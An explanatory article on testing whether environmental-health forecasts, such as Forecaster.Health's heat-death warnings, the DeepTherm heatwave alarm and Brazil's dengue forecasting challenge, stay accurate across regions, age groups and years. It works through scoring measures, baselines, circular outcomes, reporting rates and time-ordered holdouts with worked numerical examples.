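# Testing whether environmental-health forecasts stay accurate across regions, age groups and years

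## What these forecasts predict and what it means for accuracy to hold

An environmental-health forecast predicts the harm that weather, pollution or disease-carrying insects will do to people over the coming days or months. It might predict how many deaths next week's heat will cause in a region, or how many cases of dengue (a viral fever that mosquitoes spread) a state will have next season. Most official heat warnings in Europe still use temperature alone and are issued when the forecast passes a regional limit. Newer systems add a model of how the conditions affect people's health, and so predict deaths or cases directly. These effects differ between cities, age groups and years, so a forecast can be accurate for one city, age group or year and poor for another.

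### From a weather forecast to a warning

The steps are easiest to follow in Forecaster.Health, a free public warning tool for Europe. Quijal-Zamorano, Petrova and colleagues (2024) describe its method for heat and cold in *Forecast skill assessment of an operational continental heat-cold-health forecasting system*. The method starts with temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, up to 15 days ahead. The team averages each run over a region and corrects it by the mean error of the previous 30 forecasts. If those forecasts were half a degree too cold on average, the team adds half a degree.

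Next, a regression on past daily deaths and temperatures estimates each region's response curve, which shows how the risk of death changes with temperature. The curve is a lopsided V, lowest at the temperature at which the fewest people die. The relative risk at any other temperature is the risk there divided by the risk at this lowest point. The regression also spreads the effect over time, because heat kills within about five days, while the effect of cold starts a day or two later and lasts for weeks.

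The fraction of a day's deaths due to temperature is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. At an RR of 1.25, the fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, so if 50 people die in the region that day, temperature accounts for 10 of the deaths. The website shows the risk as a colour, from no risk to extreme risk, for the date, region and population group the user picks.

Each step adds error, and the amount varies from place to place. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues measured how many days ahead forecasts stay useful. In summer, temperature forecasts stayed useful for 9.5 days and death forecasts for 8.3. In winter the two were almost equal, at 10.7 and 10.5 days. The summer gap between them reached two days in parts of western and central Europe and was smaller around the Mediterranean. The gap comes from the V-shaped curve relating temperature to deaths. Where many summer days fall on the cold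 side of the curve's lowest point, a small temperature error can put a day on the wrong side.

A better weather forecast does not necessarily give a better death forecast. In *Forecasting European temperature-related mortality in Summer 2024*, Holmberg and Olivetti (2026) fed one physics-based and one AI weather model into curves relating temperature to deaths in European cities. At every lead time, the AI model had a slightly smaller average temperature error but led to too few predicted deaths. The physics-based model led to too few at short lead times and too many at long ones. The curve is steep at its hot end, so a one-degree error changes predicted deaths far more on a very hot day than on a mild one. One summer is a small sample, but the same effect should occur in any hot year.

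### Three forecasting systems

*Modular Deep-Learning-Based Early Warning System for Deadly Heatwave Prediction* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepTherm, which predicts up to five days ahead whether a coming heatwave in Spain will be deadly. It uses a neural network, rather than a temperature-response curve, to predict total deaths from the last 14 days of deaths and weather. A separate regression uses only the calendar (day of the week, day of the year, holidays) to predict baseline mortality, the deaths expected on a day without the hazard. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus baseline mortality, and DeepTherm forecasts them by subtracting the predicted baseline from the predicted total. It raises a level 1 alarm if the predicted excess passes 15% of the baseline on any day of the heatwave, and a level 2 alarm if it passes 30%. With a baseline of 40 deaths and a predicted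 total of 48, the excess is 20%, which triggers only a level 1 alarm. The paper uses the same kind of baseline to classify which past heatwaves were deadly. The data cover twelve provinces from 2015 to 2023 and their capital cities from 1995 to 2023.

The Barcelona Institute for Global Health (ISGlobal) launched Forecaster.Health in June 2024 with forecasts of deaths from heat and cold by sex and age. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Forecaster.Health Now Issues Health Alerts of Air Pollution for Vulnerable Populations* (2025) announced a second set of forecasts, based on predicted levels of four air pollutants, up to four days ahead for 653 regions in 31 countries. The evidence on the system's skill covers a smaller area. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues fitted curves relating temperature to deaths using data from 1998 to 2012 in 147 regions of 16 countries, and scored forecasts for 2009 to 2020.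 Death records don't list temperature as a cause, so they compared deaths computed from forecast temperatures with deaths computed from measured temperatures, using the same curve for both. As they acknowledge, this tests the weather forecasts but not the curve. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* (Janoš, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, extends the work to 654 regions and reports reliable forecasts of heat emergencies at least a week ahead, even for highly vulnerable regions and groups.

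The third case is a yearly dengue forecasting challenge that two Brazilian projects, the alert system Infodengue and the data platform Mosqlimate, have run since 2024 in partnership with the health institute Fiocruz and the Getulio Vargas Foundation (The Global Health Network, 2025). In the first round, six teams forecast two seasons in five states. The second round had 15 teams and 19 models, 15 of which went into the final analysis (Coelho, 2025, *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*). The teams predicted weekly cases in every state for the seasons 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25, and then for 2025–26, which had not yet happened. For each season they could use data from 2010 up to late June, while the season itself runs from October to the following October. The last forecast week is about 15 months after the last observation, well beyond the range of weather forecasts. Some models extrapolate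 from past case counts, others simulate transmission, and others learn statistical links between climate and cases. The organisers combine them into an ensemble by taking the median of their predictions, and Brazil's health authorities use the result for planning.

### Four meanings of "it generalises"

Xu and colleagues sum up their tests of DeepTherm as showing "consistent, robust, and accurate performance across diverse regions, time periods, and population groups". Readers should be able to test such a claim, and the first step is to break it into parts. A forecast can generalise in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

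The most modest claim is that the forecast stays accurate on later dates in places whose records the model trained on. Testing this requires a holdout, which is data that modellers keep out of training and tuning and use only to score the finished model. In a temporal holdout, all the test dates come after the training data ends. Many studies use rolling-origin evaluation, in which modellers train on data up to a date, forecast the next period, then move the date forward and repeat. DeepTherm's yearly tests and the Brazilian challenge's seasons both follow this pattern.

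Accuracy in new places is a stronger claim, and testing it requires a spatial holdout, which is a test on places whose health records were not used in training. The twelve-city results table for DeepTherm reports temporal holdouts instead. DeepTherm's scores for each city begin in the third year of that city's records, after training on local deaths, and the calendar regression is refitted every year on the two most recent years. The table therefore gives little guidance to a city that has only just begun to collect daily death counts, such as one in Greece. Xu and colleagues list the Spain-only validation as a limitation.

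A forecast can predict the total number of deaths correctly and still be wrong for particular population groups. Suppose it predicts 100 deaths, with 90 among people over 65 and 10 among younger people. If 100 people die but the true split is 80 and 20, the forecast missed half the deaths in the younger group. Only a separate score for each group would show this. A stratum (plural strata) is any slice of the test data with its own score, such as an age group, a province or a year. DeepTherm's makers provide some evidence by age group, since they ran it again on deaths under 65 and on deaths at 65 and over.

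The last claim concerns accuracy in unusual years. *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* reports a test on Brazil's 2022–23 season, when 1,436,034 cases occurred, just above the forecast's 75th percentile of 1,405,191. The next season had 6,454,020 cases, about four and a half times as many. A good score in the first season is very little evidence of accuracy in the second, although both are proper temporal holdouts. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that in the challenge's 2024 round, performance varied between years and places and no model was consistently best, especially in the atypical 2024 season. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* reports that recent disruptions to the seasonal pattern also made accurate forecasting harder in Vietnam's Mekong Delta.

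Forecasts can also miss unusually quiet seasons. For 2025–26 the Brazilian organisers expected 1.8 million probable dengue cases, according to Coelho's slides of 31 October (2025). Ministério da Saúde's *Nota Informativa Nº 10/2026-CGARB/DEDT/SVSA/MS* (2026) reported 392,816 from January to mid-June 2026, 73% fewer than in the same weeks of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so the size of the error is uncertain. But dengue in Brazil usually peaks around April, so cases outside the counted weeks seem unlikely to make up the difference of 1.4 million.

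Accuracy in one setting does not establish accuracy in another. Suppose the forecast for each week is the average dengue case count for that week over the past five years. This rule may do quite well in a state with long records and an ordinary season. It cannot produce a number in a state without records, and in a season like 2023–24 its forecasts are several times too low. Conversely, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the centre's own model was among the best in the extreme 2024 epidemic, but that is no reason to expect it to lead in a normal year.

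### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

Each of these claims needs a number. If a forecast either raises an alarm or doesn't, every score is calculated from a table of four counts. Here is an invented example for 100 heatwaves in one region.

| | Deadly | Not deadly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No alarm | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 70%. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right. Precision is the share of alarms that a deadly heatwave followed, and recall is the share of deadly heatwaves that got an alarm. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either one is low. (Xu and colleagues print the formula without the 2, but the F1 scores in their tables generally follow the usual version.)

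These numbers mean little without a reference forecast, a simple rule that the model has to beat. An obvious one for this region is to raise an alarm for every heatwave.

| Score | Calculation for the model | Model | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (63 + 15) / 100 | 78% | 70% |
| Precision | 63 / 78 | 81% | 70% |
| Recall | 63 / 70 | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.81 × 0.90 / (0.81 + 0.90) | 85% | 82% |

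An F1 of 85% sounds impressive until one sees that a siren stuck in the "on" position gets 82%.

The skill score measures a model's improvement over the reference forecast, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's errors to the reference's errors. The model made 22 mistakes and the constant alarm made 30, so the model's skill score for accuracy is 1 − 22/30 = 0.27. Comparing against a reference is useful because some forecasts are more accurate only when the weather is easier to forecast, according to an online guide by weather-forecast specialists, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research.

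Suppose the same model is used in a region where only 20 heatwaves in 100 are deadly, and it still catches 90% of the deadly ones and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones. It produces 18 hits, 2 misses, 40 false alarms and 40 correct non-alarms. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls from 81% to 31% and accuracy from 78% to 58%. The best simple rule here is never to raise the alarm, which makes only 20 mistakes against the model's 42, so the skill score is 1 − 42/20 = −1.1. A gap in precision or accuracy between two strata can therefore come entirely from their different base rates.

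The guide calls recall the "hit rate". Its "false alarm ratio" is 1 minus precision, which is 15/78 or 19% in the first table. The "false alarm rate" is a different measure, which divides the same 15 false alarms by the 30 harmless heatwaves to give 50%.

### Scores for forecasts given as ranges

For each week, the Brazilian teams submit a median and four ranges, which should contain the true count 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. The organisers score them with the weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure for forecasts given as ranges, where lower is better. It adds together how far the median was from the true count, how wide the ranges were, and how far the true count fell outside them. Ranges so wide that they always contain the true count therefore score poorly.

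With a single 50% range, the WIS is the sum of three parts, divided by 1.5. The parts are half the distance between the median and the truth, a quarter of the range's width, and the full distance by which the truth missed the range. If the median is 100 cases, the range is 70 to 130, and 150 cases occur, the parts are 25, 15 and 20, and the WIS is 60 / 1.5 = 40. If 115 cases occur instead, the parts are 7.5, 15 and 0, and the WIS is 15. A wider 50% range of 40 to 160 would score 25 on those same 115 cases. The weight on width is smaller for ranges meant to contain the truth more often (a tenth for an 80% range), and with the challenge's four ranges the divisor is 4.5.

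The WIS grows with the size of the counts. If every number in the example were ten times larger, as for a state with ten times the cases, the WIS would rise from 40 to 400 even though the forecast would be no worse in proportion. Coelho therefore adds up the weekly scores and divides by the total number of cases in the season, which gives 0.27 in both versions of the example. The challenge then uses these adjusted values to compute a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ensemble's score to an individual model's score. Coelho reports that an ensemble of the five top-ranked models was on average 12% more accurate than the best single model. This figure compares the ensemble with another model, so it doesn't show how far either beat a simple rule such as last year's curve.

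## Choosing the outcome the forecast is scored against

All these scores compare a forecast with what happened, but no register records the true number of heat deaths. When an 88-year-old with heart disease dies in a heatwave, the doctor will usually record heart disease as the cause. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that counting only deaths officially attributed to heat understates the toll about tenfold. Researchers therefore estimate heat deaths with a statistical model and score forecasts against that estimate. Two regions can get different scores simply because the estimate is better in one than in the other. Dengue forecasters do have a count, but it includes only the cases that doctors report, and reporting also varies between places and years.

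### Estimating baseline and excess deaths

The observed deaths in an excess-death estimate come from the death register, but the baseline has to come from a model because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the heat.

Daily death counts are usually modeled with quasi-Poisson regression. A Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate, and its variance equals its average. With an average of 50 deaths a day, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7, so most days fall between 36 and 64. Real death counts vary more than this, because an influenza wave affects many people at once. Quasi-Poisson regression allows for this by letting the variance be a multiple of the average and estimating that multiple from the data. It models the logarithm of expected deaths as a sum of terms, so each term multiplies the expected count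 by some factor.

For DeepTherm's calendar regression, with invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the region's daily deaths from all causes over the past two years.
2. Fit the regression. Suppose it gives a starting level of 50 deaths a day, a factor of 0.90 for mid-July and a factor of 1.02 for Mondays.
3. Multiply these for the date in question. A Monday in mid-July has a baseline of 50 × 0.90 × 1.02 = 45.9 deaths.
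4. Subtract the baseline from the observed deaths. If 54 people died, the excess is 8.1 deaths, or 18% of the baseline.

Xu and colleagues treat the baseline as the deaths to expect without heat because the regression has no temperature term. But the two training years include heatwaves and epidemics, and those deaths raise the baseline. The baseline for 2022, for example, is fitted to the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The paper also describes the day of the year as a single number from 0 to 365. If the regression uses that number directly, the baseline can only rise or fall steadily from January to December, so it would miss the usual winter peak, be too high in summer and hide some deadly heatwaves.

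Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues include temperature in the regression for Forecaster.Health, using the values for the day itself and the 21 days before it. The regression also has a smooth curve over time that follows seasons and long-term trends, and a factor for each weekday. The baseline is the number of deaths the fitted model predicts when the temperature stays at the level at which the fewest people die. A second step pools the regions' temperature curves, so that the estimates for a region with few deaths also use data from the others.

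The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which publishes England's official heat-death figures, uses a simpler method, without regression, for its main estimate. According to its *Quality and methodology information* (2026), it calculates a baseline by averaging daily deaths over the 14 ordinary days before a hot spell and the 14 after it. It then subtracts this baseline from the daily average during the spell and multiplies the difference by the length of the spell in days. If the baseline is 1,300 deaths a day and the average during a five-day spell is 1,360, the estimate is 60 × 5 = 300 heat deaths. Mistry and Gasparrini (2024), in *Real-time forecast of temperature-related excess mortality at small-area level*, divide the annual death rate by 365.25 and use the result as the baseline for every day. They accept that this ignores the seasons, but it works in places that have no daily death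 records.

The choice of baseline can change which regions or years look badly forecast, so a test should use the same baseline for every region, age group and year. Official series also need checking for changes in method. Until 2019, UKHSA compared hot spells with the same dates in the previous five years, but it dropped that method because of the pandemic. It also changed its definition of a hot spell for the 2025 report.

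### When the truth comes from the forecast's own curve

Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues use the same curve to calculate the forecast deaths and the deaths they call "observations", so any error in the curve cancels out. Suppose a region's curve gives a relative risk of 1.25 at 30°C when the true value is 1.50. If the forecast and measured temperatures are both 30°C, both calculations attribute 20% of the day's deaths to temperature when the true share is 33%, and the forecast still gets a perfect score.

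The study's death records end in 2012, so no death records entered the scores for eight of the twelve test years. The scores measure how much errors in the temperature forecast grow when they pass through the curve, and how quickly those errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, but not whether the predicted number of people died.

The paper gives two reasons for this design. Death registers have no code for temperature, and a health agency needs to know how many days ahead the forecasts stay useful, which depends on how the curve transforms weather errors. Both are good reasons, but the design doesn't support one of the paper's conclusions, that the skill of health warning systems depends mostly on the weather forecast and much less on the epidemiological model. The test can't establish this because the curve's errors cancel.

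Holmberg and Olivetti use the same design but describe it more cautiously, as a way to measure weather errors by their effect on health, which is enough for comparing two weather models.

Scoring a forecast against modelled deaths leaves out the uncertainty in the modelled figure, which is large. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* estimates 62,775 heat deaths in 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from 36,765 to 84,379. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* gives 50,391 deaths in 854 cities for summer 2026, a figure that also comes from temperature curves rather than a count of deaths.

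### Checking the curve against registered deaths

When a forecast is scored against deaths modelled with the same temperature–mortality curve, errors in the curve cancel out. Data from England allow the curve to be tested separately. Each year UKHSA fits a curve to the previous five summers, applies it to the temperatures that actually occurred, and compares the result with its estimate from registered deaths, so errors in the weather forecast play no part. UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) gives 3,039 modelled heat deaths for summer 2025 and 1,504 observed (95% confidence interval 936 to 2,072). The modelled figure was too high in all five hot spells. Even with perfect weather data, a forecast built on this curve could have predicted twice the observed deaths.

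The curve may not be the only cause of the gap. Some heat deaths occur a few days after a hot spell ends, and in July 2025 a single ordinary day separated two spells. UKHSA's method counts such days as baseline, which lowers the observed estimate. UKHSA still thinks modelling limitations alone are unlikely to explain the gap. It lists other possible causes, including heat alerts, the response of health and care services, and a warm late spring that may have prompted people to take precautions early.

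If alerts save lives, they can make an accurate forecast look wrong. For example, if a forecast of 100 deaths leads to a warning that prevents 40 of them, the forecast will look 40 deaths too high. This apparent error will be largest in the regions that respond best to warnings. For this reason, Mistry and Gasparrini stress that their output is "expected" deaths under stated assumptions, not an estimate of observed deaths.

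The gap also changes from year to year. UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) estimates 753 heat deaths in the May 2026 heatwave and 2,124 in June. Academics using temperature curves had estimated about 550 and 2,200 for England and Wales. UKHSA warns against comparing the two directly, and its own figures are provisional. Still, the curves were not far too high this time, so halving every forecast because of 2025 would have been a mistake. The curves were probably too low in May, when the heatwave came unusually early, after a cool period, and people may not have been ready for it.

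Another option is to score predictions of all deaths, which, unlike excess deaths, are recorded in the register. Wang, Nikolaou and colleagues (2024) did this in *High-resolution modeling and projection of heat-related mortality in Germany under climate change*, with a model that predicts daily deaths from temperature. On warm days in the validation years, 2019 and 2020, its typical error was 84 deaths a day for the whole country. If about 2,500 people die on an average day, chance alone moves the count by about √2,500 = 50, and they estimated that the smallest error any model could achieve is between 45 and 60. An error of 84 is therefore fairly close to the best possible.

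This outcome avoids circularity, but it is a crude test of how well a model predicts heat deaths. Most deaths on a warm day have nothing to do with heat, so a model can score well by getting the baseline right. The model explained 83% of the variation in deaths on warm days but only 49% over all days, because influenza and COVID-19 dominate the variation at other times of year. The score also covers Germany as a whole, while the model makes predictions for 400 districts.

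### When the label shares its baseline with the forecast

The circularity in DeepTherm is only partial. Xu and colleagues label past heatwaves by the same 15% and 30% rule that triggers the alarms, but they use observed deaths instead of predicted ones. They build the baseline the same way for the labels and the alarms, so any error in it affects both.

Suppose 50 people die on a normal summer day in some province, but the regression gives a baseline of 40. If a mild heatwave kills nobody, 50 people still die that day. That is 25% above the baseline, so the heatwave is labelled deadly at level 1. The neural network, which uses the last 14 days of deaths, correctly predicts 50 and raises an alarm, which is scored as a hit.

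DeepTherm's scores therefore measure how well the system predicts total deaths, up to five days ahead, relative to a particular baseline. This skill is real and does not depend on a correct temperature curve, but the scores do not show whether heat caused the deaths above the baseline. Xu and colleagues concede that their excess may include deaths from other events, but call it a robust proxy. They use it because most places publish only total deaths, so a system that needs no other mortality data can run in many more of them.

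A tester can weaken the link created by the shared baseline. A forecaster has to predict the baseline from past data, but a tester can also use data from the weeks after the heatwave, as UKHSA does. Relabelling the heatwaves with a baseline that includes those weeks, and checking whether the same provinces still score best, would show how much the shared baseline matters.

### One threshold, two cities

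Even with a perfect baseline, the 15% rule has a second problem, because the same percentage means different things in a small city and a large one. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It assumes 9 deaths per 1,000 people a year, spread evenly over the year, with purely random (Poisson) variation from day to day and no heat effect.

Toledo city has 84,000 people and averages about 2.07 deaths a day. The threshold, 15% above that average, is 2.38 deaths, so three deaths are enough to cross it. The chance of three or more deaths on an ordinary day is 34%, and the chance of this happening at least once in five days is 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 88%. Madrid city has 3.26 million people and about 80 deaths a day. Crossing the threshold there takes 93 deaths, which has a 9% chance on any one day and about a 37% chance over five.

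If heat had no effect, the rule would still label 88% of five-day spells deadly in Toledo and 37% in Madrid. It actually labelled 22 of 25 heatwaves deadly in Toledo (88%) and 98 of 166 in Madrid (59%). The exact match for Toledo is partly luck, since real heatwaves differ in length, fewer people die in summer than in winter, and death counts vary more than the calculation assumes. But Toledo's labels could still be almost entirely noise. In Madrid, heat probably explains much of the difference between 37% and 59%.

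The two cities differ more at level 2. In Toledo, three deaths also pass the 30% threshold on an average day, so the two levels are nearly the same. The paper labels only 15 of the 25 heatwaves level 2 because the threshold rises to four deaths on days with a slightly higher baseline. In Madrid, reaching the 30% threshold takes 105 deaths, which chance alone would produce in about 2% of five-day spells. The paper labels 34 of Madrid's 166 heatwaves (20%) level 2, so a level 2 label there is good evidence that something unusual happened.

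Precision depends partly on how often the chosen outcome occurs, so it can't be compared directly between cities. DeepTherm's precision for level 1 is 86% in Toledo and 68% in Madrid, but an alarm for every heatwave would have had a precision of 88% in Toledo and 59% in Madrid. DeepTherm was therefore more precise than constant alarms only in Madrid. The same problem arises within a city when a tester splits deaths by age, because each group has fewer deaths than the whole population.

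### Better rules for small counts

A good rule should usually classify a spell as deadly when heat affects deaths, and rarely when it doesn't. The table gives the chance that each of three rules classifies the spell as deadly under the same assumptions as before, first with no heat effect and then with heat adding 20% to deaths on each of the five days.

| Rule | Toledo, no effect | Toledo, heat adds 20% | Madrid, no effect | Madrid, heat adds 20% |
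|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% above baseline on any day | 88% | 95% | 37% | 99% |
| 15% above baseline over the five-day total | 34% | 59% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Above the 99% noise limit on any day | 3% | 7% | 4% | 78% |

The second rule adds up the deaths over the whole spell, so high and low days partly cancel out. It works well in Madrid and helps somewhat in Toledo. However, a single day with very many deaths among four ordinary ones may no longer count.

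The third rule sets the threshold at the count that random variation would reach on fewer than 1% of ordinary days, which is 7 deaths in Toledo and 103 in Madrid. *Is Excess Mortality Returning to Pre-Pandemic Levels?* uses a similar rule for yearly deaths in Spain, counting an excess only when mortality passes the upper 99% limit of the prediction. That rule is adapted from the indicators of MoMo, the country's daily mortality monitoring system. With this kind of rule, a label means about the same thing in both cities. But deaths in Toledo must more than triple for a day to get the label, so the rule would miss nearly every heatwave that raises deaths there by 20%.

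A city with two deaths a day provides too little data in five days for any threshold to solve this, but a larger area provides enough. The province of Toledo has 743,000 people and about 18 deaths a day. The 15% rule on single days still fails there because it has a 72% chance of labelling an ordinary spell deadly. The rule on five-day totals lowers that chance to 7% and detects 66% of spells in which heat adds 20% to deaths. However, a province-wide label can hide a difference between the city and the villages around it.

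UKHSA also warns against reading much into its local figures, because small changes in daily deaths look large in proportion. In summer 2025, it could distinguish heat deaths from zero in only four of the local areas it reports on (London, Bedfordshire, West Midlands and Essex).

### Reported cases are not infections

A dengue case enters the statistics only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor suspects dengue and someone files the report. The number of reported cases is thus the number of infections multiplied by a reporting rate that nobody measures directly.

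A reporting rate that stays constant over time does little harm, even if it differs between states. Suppose two states have equal epidemics, but one reports half as many cases. A model trained on each state's own reports will forecast half as many cases there, and half as many will be reported. The WIS will also be half as large, but dividing it by total cases, as Coelho does, gives both states the same score apart from random variation. That variation is about 10% of a weekly count of 100 and 20% of a count of 25, so the state that reports less will tend to score somewhat worse with an equally good model.

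A change in the reporting rate between training and testing can make a good forecast score badly. Say a state has 10,000 infections every season and normally reports 40% of them, so the model forecasts 4,000 cases. If reporting drops to 30%, only 3,000 cases appear and the forecast is a third too high, even though the number of infections was the same as before. Dividing by total cases can't correct this. The pandemic was likely to cause such a change. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on dengue in Brazil* examines weekly cases in all 27 Brazilian federal units from 2014 to 2020. It uses the number of HIV-related treatments and planned hospital admissions to track whether people were still going to the doctor and whether care was available. A tester who finds a poor score for 2020 could check the same kind of evidence before concluding that the model was at fault.

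Late reports have a similar but temporary effect. Brazilian doctors must report a suspected case within a week, but according to *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, no more than 90% of cases arrive within nine weeks. If 900 of 1,000 cases are in the database when the tester scores the forecast, a perfect forecast of 1,000 looks 11% too high. Forecasts will look worse in states where offices process reports more slowly. The simplest fix is to wait and score every state on data downloaded on the same late date. For this reason, UKHSA publishes its heat report the following spring, when it expects about 97% of the summer's deaths to be registered.

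The definition of a case also matters. The Global Health Network lists probable cases as the Brazilian challenge's target, while Infodengue's alerts use all suspected cases because laboratory confirmation takes longer and often misses true infections. Suspected cases include some that doctors later rule out, so a model trained on one series and scored on the other would seem biased just because the two series count cases differently.

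### A second outcome

Every outcome has its own errors, so it helps to score the forecast against a second outcome whose errors have a different source. For dengue, this could be hospital admissions, which *Ambient temperature and dengue hospitalization in Brazil* takes from a national database of every admission that the public health system pays for. This database is separate from the case reports, and people with severe dengue are more likely to seek care whatever the circumstances. If a model's forecasts for one state are far above reported cases, but admissions there match what the forecast number of cases led to in earlier years, a fall in reporting is the more likely explanation. If admissions are low too, the model probably overestimated the epidemic.

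The admissions database leaves out patients who pay privately, and the share of such patients differs between states. Palmer, Motta and colleagues (2026) note in *Dengue hospitalizations in Brazil* that the data often become available only weeks after the patient enters hospital.

Testers can check the two ways of estimating heat deaths against each other. For France in August 2003, *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* plots both deaths above the usual average and deaths calculated from a temperature curve. A forecast that scores well in a region on both measures has much stronger support than one tested only against its own curve. Where the two measures disagree, as they did in England in 2025, testers should report both scores, because choosing one would mean assuming how many people the heat killed.

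## Holding out years

Forecasts issued before the event are the best evidence of accuracy, but few exist. Forecaster.Health started in June 2024, and by the end of 2025 the Brazilian challenge had covered only two seasons in advance. Testers therefore rerun the model on past years and try to give it only the information a forecaster would have had at the time. The scores depend heavily on how strictly they do this.

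### Rolling-origin evaluation step by step

The origin is the date on which the forecaster would have issued the forecast. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose an origin and the period to forecast.
2. Collect the data that a forecaster would have had on that date.
3. Choose the model's inputs, its settings and any alarm threshold using only those data.
4. Fit the model, make the forecast and save it.
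5. Move the origin forward, usually by a year, and repeat from step 2.
6. Score the saved forecasts against the final health data, separately for each test year.

Coelho gives this timeline for the 2025 dengue challenge in the numbered weeks that health agencies use. Week 25 falls in late June and week 41 in early October.

| Origin | Training data | Gap | Season to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2010 to week 25 of 2022 | 15 weeks | week 41 of 2022 to week 40 of 2023 |
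| June 2023 | 2010 to week 25 of 2023 | 15 weeks | week 41 of 2023 to week 40 of 2024 |
| June 2024 | 2010 to week 25 of 2024 | 15 weeks | week 41 of 2024 to week 40 of 2025 |
| June 2025 | 2010 to week 25 of 2025 | 15 weeks | week 41 of 2025 to week 40 of 2026 |

The gap between training and test should match the delay in real use. Brazil's health authorities need the forecast before the season starts, so the teams can't use data from the 15 weeks between late June and early October. If a tester let them train up to week 40, they would see case counts from just before the season, and the first weeks would look easier to forecast than they are.

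Dengue cases change slowly from month to month, so a forecast one month ahead can score well just by repeating the current count. Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, forecast cases one month ahead in 14 provinces of northern Peru. Their simplest rule, which repeats the current month's count, had a weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 0.38 on the logarithm of cases. The best of their 15 more elaborate models had 0.34. Repeating the current month's count would be nearly useless 15 months ahead, so a good score at one month is little evidence of how well a model would forecast a whole season.

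### How much history to train on

The Brazilian teams use an expanding window, in which the training data always start in 2010 and grow with each forecast origin. In a sliding window the start also moves forward, so the model always trains on the same number of recent years, such as the latest five. DeepTherm combines the two approaches. Its neural network starts each year from the previous year's weights and trains further, while the calendar regression behind its baseline uses only the latest two years.

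Suppose a state usually has 10,000 dengue cases a season and then has 65,000 in one season. A forecast that averages the last 14 seasons rises to about 13,900, and one that averages the last three rises to about 28,300. If the jump starts a lasting change, the three-season average adapts sooner. If the jump is a one-off, the three-season average gives forecasts that are far too high for three seasons.

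One season can also shift the forecasts of a model with a longer training window. In *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, the forecast national 75th percentile was 2,213,282 cases for 2024–25, about 58% higher than for 2022–23, mainly because the training data now included the record 2023–24 season. The tester should use the same training window as the live system will, and compare other windows only within the training years.

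The term "expanding window" can also refer to a weaker test. DHIS2's *Evaluation Pipeline* describes the test built into Chap, a forecasting tool that works with DHIS2, the health-data software used by many ministries. Chap trains the model once, on the data before the first origin. At later origins it gives the model the newer case counts as input but does not refit it. This saves computing time, but it probably understates the accuracy of a system that is retrained every year.

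The same guide gives an example with 20 months of data and three three-month tests, each starting one month after the last. The nine forecasts cover only five different months, and the 18th month counts three times. Starting each test a full year after the last avoids the overlap and gives each test a whole season.

### Tuning only on the past

Test years can also influence a model through the people who build it. If they try 20 versions, score each one on 2022 and keep the best, part of that version's 2022 score is luck, and 2022 is no longer a holdout.

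Mills and colleagues chose each model's climate inputs using time-ordered tests within the 2010 to 2017 data, then scored the models on data from 2018 to 2021. They warned against relying on the scores from the earlier period because they had adjusted their models after seeing those data.

Coelho ranked the dengue models on the first two validation seasons, combined the best five into an ensemble, and rightly compared the ensemble with the models on the third season. But the seasons were over, or nearly over, when the teams built their models in 2025, and limiting the training data can't stop a team from adjusting its model after seeing how it performed. Only the 2025–26 forecast avoided this problem, and it was far above the number of reported cases.

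Xu and colleagues list the settings of their network, DeepTherm, but not how they chose them. They also tried alarm thresholds from 1% to 50% on the test heatwaves and found that 20% to 25% was a robust range for level 1 alarms in the provinces. This doesn't affect their main scores, which use the original 15%, but an agency that adopted the new range would need to test it on new years of data to find out how well it works.

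Even scaling the inputs can leak information from later years into forecasts for earlier ones. In the main text, Xu and colleagues describe scaling each input by its past minimum and maximum, but in the supplement they refer to values from "all available data". If those data include later years, the weather of 2022 slightly affects the forecasts for 1997.

### Why random splits and leave-one-year-out flatter a forecast

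Machine-learning researchers often test a model on a random fifth of the cases. This works when the cases are independent, which neighbouring days are not. If deaths are high on 14 and 16 July and both days are in the training data, a flexible model can predict 15 July accurately by interpolating between them. A real forecaster could not do this on 14 July, because the count for the 16th would not exist yet.

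Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, tested how well different procedures estimate a forecast's error by comparing each estimate with the error on withheld data. They used 96 artificial data sets and 17 real environmental ones. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, tended to underestimate the error, though keeping neighbouring observations together in blocks seemed to help. Estimates from time-ordered holdouts could change a lot with the size of the test set.

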